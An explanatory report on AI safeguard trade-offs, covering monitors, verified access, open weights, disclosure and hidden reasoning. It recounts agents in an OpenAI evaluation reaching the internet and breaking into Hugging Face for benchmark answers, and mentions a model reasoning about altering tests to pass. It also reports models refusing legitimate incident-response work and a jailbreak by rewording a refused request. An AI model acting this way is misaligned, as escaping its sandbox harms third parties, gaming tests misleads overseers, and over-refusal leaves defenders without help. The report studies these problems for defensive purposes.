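Failing closed, or blocking access when a check can't be completed, can shut out every user. In June 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Developers who expect to fail closed should plan in advance how to restore service.

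### Limiting what a broken monitor can do

Rescorla's advice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. The same advice suits the models that watch them:

- Give each monitor the least privilege it needs. Most need only to read text and return a verdict, so they should have no passwords, no internet access and no power to change files. A hijacked monitor could then give wrong verdicts but could not send data away.
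- Cap the time and tokens that each check may use, and decide in advance what happens at the limit. Agents should not all wait in one queue, or a single poisoned document can delay everyone.
- Combine safeguards that fail in different ways. A probe and a text classifier are a better pair than two copies of the same classifier. For actions such as payments, a fixed spending limit in ordinary software works however persuasive the hidden text is.
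- Test for forced false alarms and delays as well as evasion. A monitor that catches every attack in a test may still be easy to stall.
- Test the software around the classifier. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, what looked like a universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, but the system had not stopped in time.

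## Safeguards that block defenders and evaluators

A safeguard can block security staff and evaluators even when nobody is attacking it, because their legitimate work involves requests that look like misuse. Security staff handle malicious code every day, and evaluators ask models to do dangerous things to find out whether they can. A safety measure that blocks security staff makes security worse, and one that blocks evaluators may lead them to underestimate what the model can do.

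### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI reduced their refusals and ran them without the classifiers that guard its public products (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a way to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, because they had inferred that it might hold the benchmark's answers.

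No human told the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of their behaviour to not giving up on tasks that seemed impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An internal research model did most of the damage. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

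Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted system, and its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. The company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of them failed, so the responders wanted a language model to help find the few that mattered.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models hosted by their developers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained large amounts of real attack code. The company did not name the models at first, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

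The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The company announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test.

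The logs referred to working credentials, so running the model locally also avoided the risk of sending secrets to another company. A hosted model would have received the credentials even if it had agreed to help. Responders who use a local model avoid both this risk and the refusals.

The account of the lockout comes mainly from Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* points out that the company is built on open models and benefits if people conclude that defenders need them. But other defenders describe the same problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly refused to analyse attack code. He therefore went without the newer models' abilities in order to avoid their safeguards.

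Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost, but its fallback limited the harm. A victim without one would have had to read the logs by hand while the intruder kept working. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Even so, Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* describes how the incident added to a policy dispute over open-weight models.

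### Why the text does not reveal the purpose

Suppose a responder finds a malicious script on a server and asks a model what it does. A criminal who has bought the same script may ask the same question before using it. If the safeguard sees only the text, it has to treat them alike:

chance of a block for the criminal = chance of a block for the responder

When attackers and defenders send the same request, a safeguard that relies on text alone blocks both groups at the same rate. Better training data cannot change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. By the test used for other trade-offs, this is a true conflict for as long as the safeguard uses only the text.

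Developers can separate many requests by how useful they are to an attacker. For example, they can let a model explain a script but block it from writing a new one, which would help an attacker more. But the wording of a request is weak evidence of intent, since an attacker can copy a defender's wording. In June 2026, security expert Katie Moussouris described to The Atlantic a White House report on a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Testers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. It refused to review the code for security issues but agreed when asked to "fix this code", and the testers then did some further steps by hand.

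The report treated this as a jailbreak, while Moussouris called it "the model working as intended". Both views have some merit. Defenders need repaired code, but anyone can compare it with the original to find the flaw, which helps attackers if other people are still running the original.

Within weeks of Fable's release, its safeguards drew complaints that they were too strict and that they were too easy to bypass. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes a researcher who said that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the US government order that led Anthropic to suspend the model in June followed reports that people could bypass the same safeguards. Refusing to read a blog post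 is a design flaw that a better classifier would fix. The dispute over repaired code is harder to resolve because the two sides disagree about whether the model should have helped at all.

### How few blocks hit an attacker

Attackers are also rare, so most blocks hit honest users, just as most flags from a private enclave would be false alarms. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The safeguard catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

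correct blocks = 100 × 0.95 = 95

wrong blocks = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of blocks that hit an attacker = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = about 0.9%

For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of what it was. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's best classifier system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even with a false-alarm rate that low, about five blocks in six would affect honest users.

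The safeguard is still worth having if stopping an attacker prevents more than 105 times the harm of an average wrong block, since there are about 105 wrong blocks for each correct one. That is easy to believe when a wrong block only makes a student rephrase a question. But a wrong block can do much more harm during a break-in, and responders, like chemists and biologists, get far more than their share of wrong blocks.

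Suppose 500 of the harmless requests come from incident responders who paste in attack logs, and the safeguard blocks 475 of them, the same rate at which it blocks real attacks. The average false-alarm rate can still be 1%, because responders send only a small share of all harmless requests. A developer that reports only the average could truthfully describe a safeguard as precise even though it is almost unusable for incident response. Reporting the rate separately for security work would reveal the problem.

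### Evaluators who could not see the block

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a restriction that users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, revealed that Fable would give deliberately weakened help with some requests about building frontier AI models. Fable's cyber and biology safeguards openly switched the user to a less capable model, but this restriction gave no notice, so even users who had read the card could not tell when it was active.

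The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that testers could not tell whether the model lacked an ability or a safeguard was blocking it. Suppose a tester sets 100 tasks in AI research and the model completes 60. If any of the 40 failures might be due to a hidden restriction, the model could be capable of anywhere from 60 to 100 of the tasks. If the system marks 25 of the failures as blocked, the tester knows that the other 15 are real failures, so the range narrows to between 60 and 85.

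Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. The share could be much higher in evaluations, because someone testing whether a model can speed up AI research may send almost nothing but the affected kind of request. Underestimating this ability is also a safety problem, since developers and governments want to know early if models can help to build their successors.

Anthropic had a security reason for hiding the restriction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can cover fewer requests and cause fewer false alarms. An attacker who rewords a request can't tell whether the new wording worked. But evaluators need the same information to interpret a score,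 so hiding the safeguard from attackers also withholds that information from evaluators.

The day after the release, Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and said it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would openly switch to its older model Opus 4.8, and software that uses the model would receive a reason for each refusal. That largely answers Kapoor's objection, provided testers record the switches, because otherwise their results will partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

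The change left the restriction in place, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Other critics questioned the motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Either motive would produce the same restriction, but a hidden restriction invites suspicion because outsiders cannot check how widely it applies.

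Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do have to remove its refusals altogether, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face incident, but they can keep other safeguards. OpenAI also ran those tests without its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved them with knowledge of the incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour. Still, a monitor allows evaluators to measure the model's full ability and alerts staff when the test gets out of control. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

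### Verified access

When a developer cannot tell from a request's text whether the sender is a defender or an attacker, it can check the sender's identity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The programme now controls access to OpenAI's security service, Daybreak. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April for organisations that look after critical software.

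| Programme | Work it covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking repairs | Approval, with most safeguards still on |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Project Glasswing | Securing critical software with Anthropic's strongest cyber models | Anthropic's own security requirements |

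These programmes have grown since the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now offers Red members specialised cyber models and fewer refusals from some of its general models, including Astra. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The program gives qualifying security professionals Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

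Verification can greatly reduce the number of wrong blocks. In the illustration, suppose 8,000 of the 9,999 wrong blocks affect people who could prove that they do security work. Exempting them leaves 1,999 wrong blocks, and the safeguard still catches 95 attackers, as long as no attacker has a verified account. Fewer than one in 20 of the remaining blocks is correct, but most of the people whom a block would harm are no longer blocked.

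The programmes leave some defenders out. SecurityBrief US reports that for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such organisations makes sense when access is scarce, but criminals also attack small hospitals and local councils. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it planned to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers. It also said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

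OpenAI's rules exclude people based on what they want to do as well as who they are. Members may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, which excludes independent researchers who look for flaws in a company's product without asking first. OpenAI also forbids members to use Daybreak in products for their own customers, so a small business cannot get the same access through its security supplier's app. Both limits guard against attackers, who could claim to be researchers or hide among a supplier's customers.

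### Getting access in an emergency

Defenders who wait until an attack to apply for verified access may get it too late. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* involves intake, an eligibility review and then setup. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over one weekend, and OpenAI admitted the company to its programme only after the attack had been contained. Earlier admission would still not have unblocked the Anthropic models that Hugging Face's responders had tried, because a defender who relies on several providers needs approval from each.

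A provider could offer emergency access to victims of cyberattacks, perhaps if a national cybersecurity agency or an incident-response company that it already knows vouches for them. Attackers would fake emergencies, so the access should expire within days and cover only reading and explaining logs. Someone would still have to be available at all hours to check requests.

Defenders are safer if they prepare for refusals beforehand. Hugging Face advises them to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends planning investigation tools around refusals. Running a model locally costs money, and a small organisation may not have the hardware. Approved access to a hosted model is a cheaper fallback, but most of Daybreak Blue's safeguards stay on, so approval does not guarantee that the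 model will accept a large file of attack commands. Defenders can test this by giving the model the logs of an old attack, with any working credentials removed.

### Stolen credentials

With verified access, attackers can get hold of a verified account instead of disguising their requests. The provider checks a person once, then sees only a login or a digital key. If attackers in the illustration send 20 of their 100 requests through stolen verified accounts, the safeguard screens the other 80 and catches 76, so the number that get through rises from 5 to 24.

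A company under attack may be losing its credentials when it most needs special access to a model with few refusals. If it keeps the key to that model on the compromised servers, the intruder could take the key and use the model against the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed how realistic this risk is. They found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials that allowed them to change data, and they harvested many more once inside.

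OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification and hardware security keys among the things for individual members to check. A hardware key is a small device that the user must have to log in, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. It does not stop an intruder who takes over the computer after the user has logged in. Automated tools usually cannot use a hardware key because they rely on a stored digital key.

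Providers can limit the damage by tying access to one project, watching for sudden changes in how a member uses it, and cancelling stolen keys quickly. Defenders can store the keys outside the systems they expect to investigate. Separating Blue from Red also helps, because a stolen Blue account mostly helps a thief analyse attacks, while a stolen Red account could help develop new ones. OpenAI is therefore right to demand stronger verification for Red, and responders who only need to read logs should not have to pass it.

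## Openness of weights, methods and model reasoning

Hugging Face's responders could use GLM 5.2 without anyone's approval because Z.ai had published its weights, and so can an attacker. A developer can also publish its methods (how its training and safeguards work) and show users the model's chain of thought. Each kind of openness helps different research and different attackers, and developers often choose one without the others. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Anthropic has described its classifiers in detail but keeps its models' weights secret.

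### What researchers do with open weights

A researcher who can only send text to a model has to judge it by its answers. With the weights, the researcher can also use interpretability methods to explain the model's behaviour from its internal activity, and can fine-tune the model to see what changes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Because Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, Lamerton and Roger could plant a secret loyalty in Qwen and then look for it. Testers can also attack an open model with the same software that criminals would use.

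The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can undo the release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer's fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

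Anyone who holds a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records could make it less safe without noticing. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

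Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control over AI more likely than closed release does. Some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes its own models.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed it over the following weekend, and on the Monday Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance,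 which develops open security tools.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. Based on the history of open-source software, they expect many independent researchers to find and fix more flaws than one company would. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the Hugging Face lockout as further evidence and asks lawmakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

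Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

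Both sides of the debate over open-weight AI have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But OpenAI signed the letter supporting open-weight AI even though it also sells closed models.

The letter is most convincing about software, where a defender can find a flaw with the same model the attacker uses and have a repair ready in days. Amodei is more convincing about biology, where the attacker's advantage does not depend on who has the better model. The open-source analogy also has a weakness, because repairing an open-source program makes its users safer, while repairing a model does not change the old copy an attacker has kept. In cases like the Hugging Face lockout, open weights are the simplest way to give defenders a model they can run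 themselves, but a developer could also license one privately.

Neither side wants a ban, so the practical disagreement is about testing. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions", and a mandatory test would be a restriction if failing it could block a release. But a test that could not block a release would be of little use for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

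### Marginal risk

A released model may be dangerous and still add little danger, because criminals can already get something similar. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not

The figure can be negative if defenders gain more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement that people should judge openness this way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure for doing so in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

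1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, again without open models.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Developers have since produced some evidence. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models, and about the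 same as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The comparison with the open models is more reassuring. Anyone can already download those models, so releasing another that matches them probably adds little risk, at least on the tasks tested. Releasing a model that matches a closed one could add a lot of risk, because a closed model with the same knowledge would refuse many dangerous questions.

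But this reasoning can justify a long series of small increases. If developers accept any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than two percentage points, twenty releases that each raise it by one point will all pass, for a total increase of twenty points. The procedure of Kapoor and colleagues reduces this problem because its baseline excludes open models. A single developer can reasonably ask what its own release would add to the models already available, but governments also need to track the total.

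### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can reduce the marginal risk by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of words common in papers on hazardous biology. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

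The team then tried to teach its models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Existing tamper-resistant methods usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models were much more resistant, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a user could supply the missing knowledge through a search tool. Another technique, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing, and this stopped the models from using such passages. But no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a serious attacker could run a much longer one. The tests were multiple-choice questions about biology,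 which only roughly measure the ability to make a weapon.

Casper and colleagues cite a test in which data filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to filter it. This secrecy about methods harms safety because other developers can't learn why a safeguard failed.

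### Does Kerckhoffs's principle hold for safeguards?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which its users can easily change, should have to stay secret. AES, a cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, follows this principle. Its design is public and its shortest keys have 128 bits, so for an attacker who tries a trillion keys per second,

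time to try every key = 2¹²⁸ / 10¹² = about 3.4 × 10²⁶ seconds, or 10¹⁹ years

Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, but cryptographers have studied the public design for over two decades without finding a practical one.

Safeguards on language models have neither a proof nor such a record, and they have no real key. The closest thing to a key is the classifier's weights, but developers can't replace those as quickly, and every verdict gives an attacker a hint about them. Suppose that each rewording of a request has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, independently of the others. Then

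chance of success in 1,000 attempts = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = over 99.99%

chance of success in 50 attempts = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = about 39.5%

A developer that closes accounts after 50 suspicious requests gains a lot of protection, provided the attacker can't open more. It loses that protection if it publishes the classifier's weights, because the attacker can then practise in private and send only the wording that works. Zhang and colleagues' attack on Llama Guard 3 was more successful with the weights than without them.

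Publishing a safeguard's general design doesn't allow this kind of practice, and it lets other developers copy the safeguard and look for mistakes in it. So designers should follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that attackers know how a safeguard works, but the principle doesn't mean that developers should publish every part. Safeguards in an open-weight model must meet a stricter standard than a cipher because the attacker holds everything. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter under roughly those conditions, then published their code and models.

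### Publishing flaws and protecting testers

Someone who finds a flaw in a safeguard has to decide whom to tell. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software, the finder reports the flaw privately to the company, allows a fixed time for repair (often 90 days), and then publishes. The deadline matters because a company can ignore a report that it expects to stay private.

Reporting a jailbreak privately and publishing it after a deadline works fairly well for hosted models, because the developer can update a classifier for every user at once. But the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so the finder may have to warn all of them. A repair may block only some wordings, so publishing the exact prompt can be risky even after the deadline. The finder can instead publish the type of flaw and how often the jailbreak worked, and give the prompt only to developers.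 With an open-weight model, no deadline can protect everyone, because attackers can keep using an unrepaired copy. The report can still help people who run the model and the developer of the next version.

Testers also risk punishment, because developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith testers. Developers would promise not to sue testers who follow disclosure rules, and would partly protect them from losing their accounts, for example through independent review of suspensions. Such promises would not bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy concerns security flaws and may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous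 medical advice.

A safe harbour for testers can guard against criminals posing as testers by setting conditions, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. A criminal who reported his jailbreak to qualify would lose the use of it once the developer fixed it. The developer could also keep blocking dangerous answers, because a safe harbour only limits the punishment for asking. This makes it one of the less risky ways to improve safeguards.

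### Hidden reasoning and distillation

The chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour that the answer conceals. For example, a model asked to repair a program may write in its reasoning that it will alter the test instead. Outside researchers want this text to find out how often such things happen, but the leading closed developers have mostly stopped showing it in full:

- OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 with a summary in place of the full text.
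- Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries in May 2025.
- Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With Claude 4, in May, it began summarising long reasoning, and it offered the full text to some customers on request.
- DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so anyone who runs the model can read all its reasoning.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly for safety, though it also named competitive advantage as a reason. It wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to please users, but it did not want users to see that unpolished text. Showing it could create pressure to train the model to write presentable reasoning, and the model might then learn to leave out its bad intentions.

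For research, summaries of a model's reasoning are a poor substitute for the full text. A second model writes them and may omit the sentence that matters. If the reasoning shows a plan to cheat in 20 conversations and the summaries mention it in only 10, a researcher who sees only the summaries cannot tell that half the cases are missing.

The competitive worry is distillation, because a rival that trains its model on another model's reasoning can teach it the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) report in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* that OpenAI renewed its 2025 accusation against DeepSeek in February 2026, when it told Congress about "ongoing efforts to free-ride". Google reported similar attempts against Gemini that month, according to Just Security.

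Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these accusations on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

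If the account is accurate, hiding the reasoning did not stop people from trying to copy it. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Answers alone are also useful for training. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.

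Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts in July 2026 as a standard technique. The signatories of the open letter also defended it, though they accepted targeted laws against unlawful copying. Much of the harm to developers is commercial, but Anthropic argues that distillation also harms security, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is a good reason to hide reasoning about dangerous subjects from anonymous users, but a weaker one to withhold reasoning about ordinary programming tasks from known researchers.

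### Access between open and closed

Developers can avoid some of these losses without giving up all the research. Casper and colleagues describe several forms of partial access to weights, and developers can similarly give partial access to methods and reasoning.

| Form of access | Loss it avoids | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release, to a small group before the public | Learning of a flaw only after the release is irreversible | Later flaws remain beyond recall |
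| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Irreversible release, and use that nobody monitors | Users disguise harmful training data |
| Split model, with some layers kept on the developer's server | Losing the power to withdraw the model | Attackers reconstruct the hidden layers |
| Open weights without the dangerous knowledge | Giving that knowledge to everyone | Users supply it or train it back in |
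| Published safeguard design, secret classifier weights | Unlimited private practice for attackers | Outsiders can't check the deployed version |
| Full reasoning for approved researchers only | Large-scale distillation by strangers | Someone leaks the text or steals an account |

Staged release costs the least and suits any developer that intends to publish anyway. Fine-tuning services let researchers study how training changes a model but not examine its internal activity. Split models are slow because the user's machine and the server must exchange data for every token. Casper and colleagues also consider encrypting the published weights so that the model works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

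Filtering produces one model for everyone. Anthropic explains that a developer that wants to offer advanced virology to an approved laboratory and withhold it from others would have to train two. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method. During pre-training, they direct what a model learns about virology, cybersecurity and other sensitive fields into separate modules, which the developer can later remove. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the data. Supporting five combinations of abilities cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

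A developer could publish such a model without its virology module and host the full version for approved laboratories. Amodei called this research a promising way to make open weights safer. But Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic does not use it in its products.

It is hard to decide how much of a model's reasoning to share. A researcher may need several thousand examples to estimate how often a model plans to cheat. That is far fewer than 16 million exchanges, but the Shanghai team needed only about 5,000 answers to build its training set. A limit on volume would therefore not be enough, and approved researchers would also have to agree not to train models on the text.

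## Restricting access inside AI developers, internal oversight and whistleblowing

AI developers can compartmentalize information, giving each employee access only to what their work requires. For example, an engineer building the payment system could not open the training code, and a researcher on one model could not read the design of the next. This makes secrets harder to steal, but it also stops employees from noticing dangers outside their own projects.

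### The case for compartments

In a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI said it kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

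The security company Hacktron said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. If OpenAI had compartmentalized this wide access, each stolen account would have opened only what its owner needed.

Compartments would have helped less, or less certainly, in the other cases that Reuters describes:

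- In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI on behalf of China. Compartments limit such a thief only if he takes material that he doesn't need for his job.
- In October, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Compartments could have kept those documents out of the tool's answers, but they don't stop a microphone, and executives discuss secrets from every compartment.
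- Later that month, the start-up Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked Anthropic and reached channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included business contacts and basic account records, which sounds much less serious.

OpenAI employees began warning about weak security before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he showed it to some board members after an outsider took details of GPT-4 from the company's Slack. Security therefore also benefits when employees can see what is going on and object to it.

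Security work can delay new models because it competes with other work for time and staff, as when a developer must choose between testing a model and hardening its servers. A former OpenAI researcher wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. However, compartmentalizing information inside a developer creates a conflict with safety that extra engineers would not remove.

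### What compartments cost safety

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so employees are often the only people who can notice a hazard. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks. Dividing access into compartments reduces the number of employees who can report that a model behaves strangely.

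Safety staff may also not know what their colleagues are training. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, investigated why the reasoning of models like Astra, the company's flagship, had become harder to monitor. A researcher who has only the finished model can measure how much harder its reasoning is to monitor. But a researcher who isn't allowed to see the model's design may have to guess at the cause, and will learn of the problem only after the company has paid for the training.

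The hardest problem is that an employee may be unable to raise a concern without disclosing a secret. Suppose an engineer learns that the next model will do most of its reasoning in internal activity that nobody can read. The engineer has to describe the design to ask a safety specialist whether it is dangerous, and this breaks the rules if the specialist has no access to the project. The engineer can leave out the technical details, but the hazard is the design itself, so a question that hides it may be too vague to answer.

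Compartments also have safety benefits, because they reduce the number of people who could tamper with a model or misuse a version that lacks safeguards, and they limit what a misbehaving AI agent with an employee's permissions can reach. Developers can keep some of these benefits without hiding much from their staff. Software can let employees use the weights without being able to copy them, as RAND recommends, and a company can tell its safety team what it is training without letting the team change anything. The conflict is therefore mainly about ideas, such as a new architecture, because anyone who understands an idea can pass it on.

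### Two hundred people or ten

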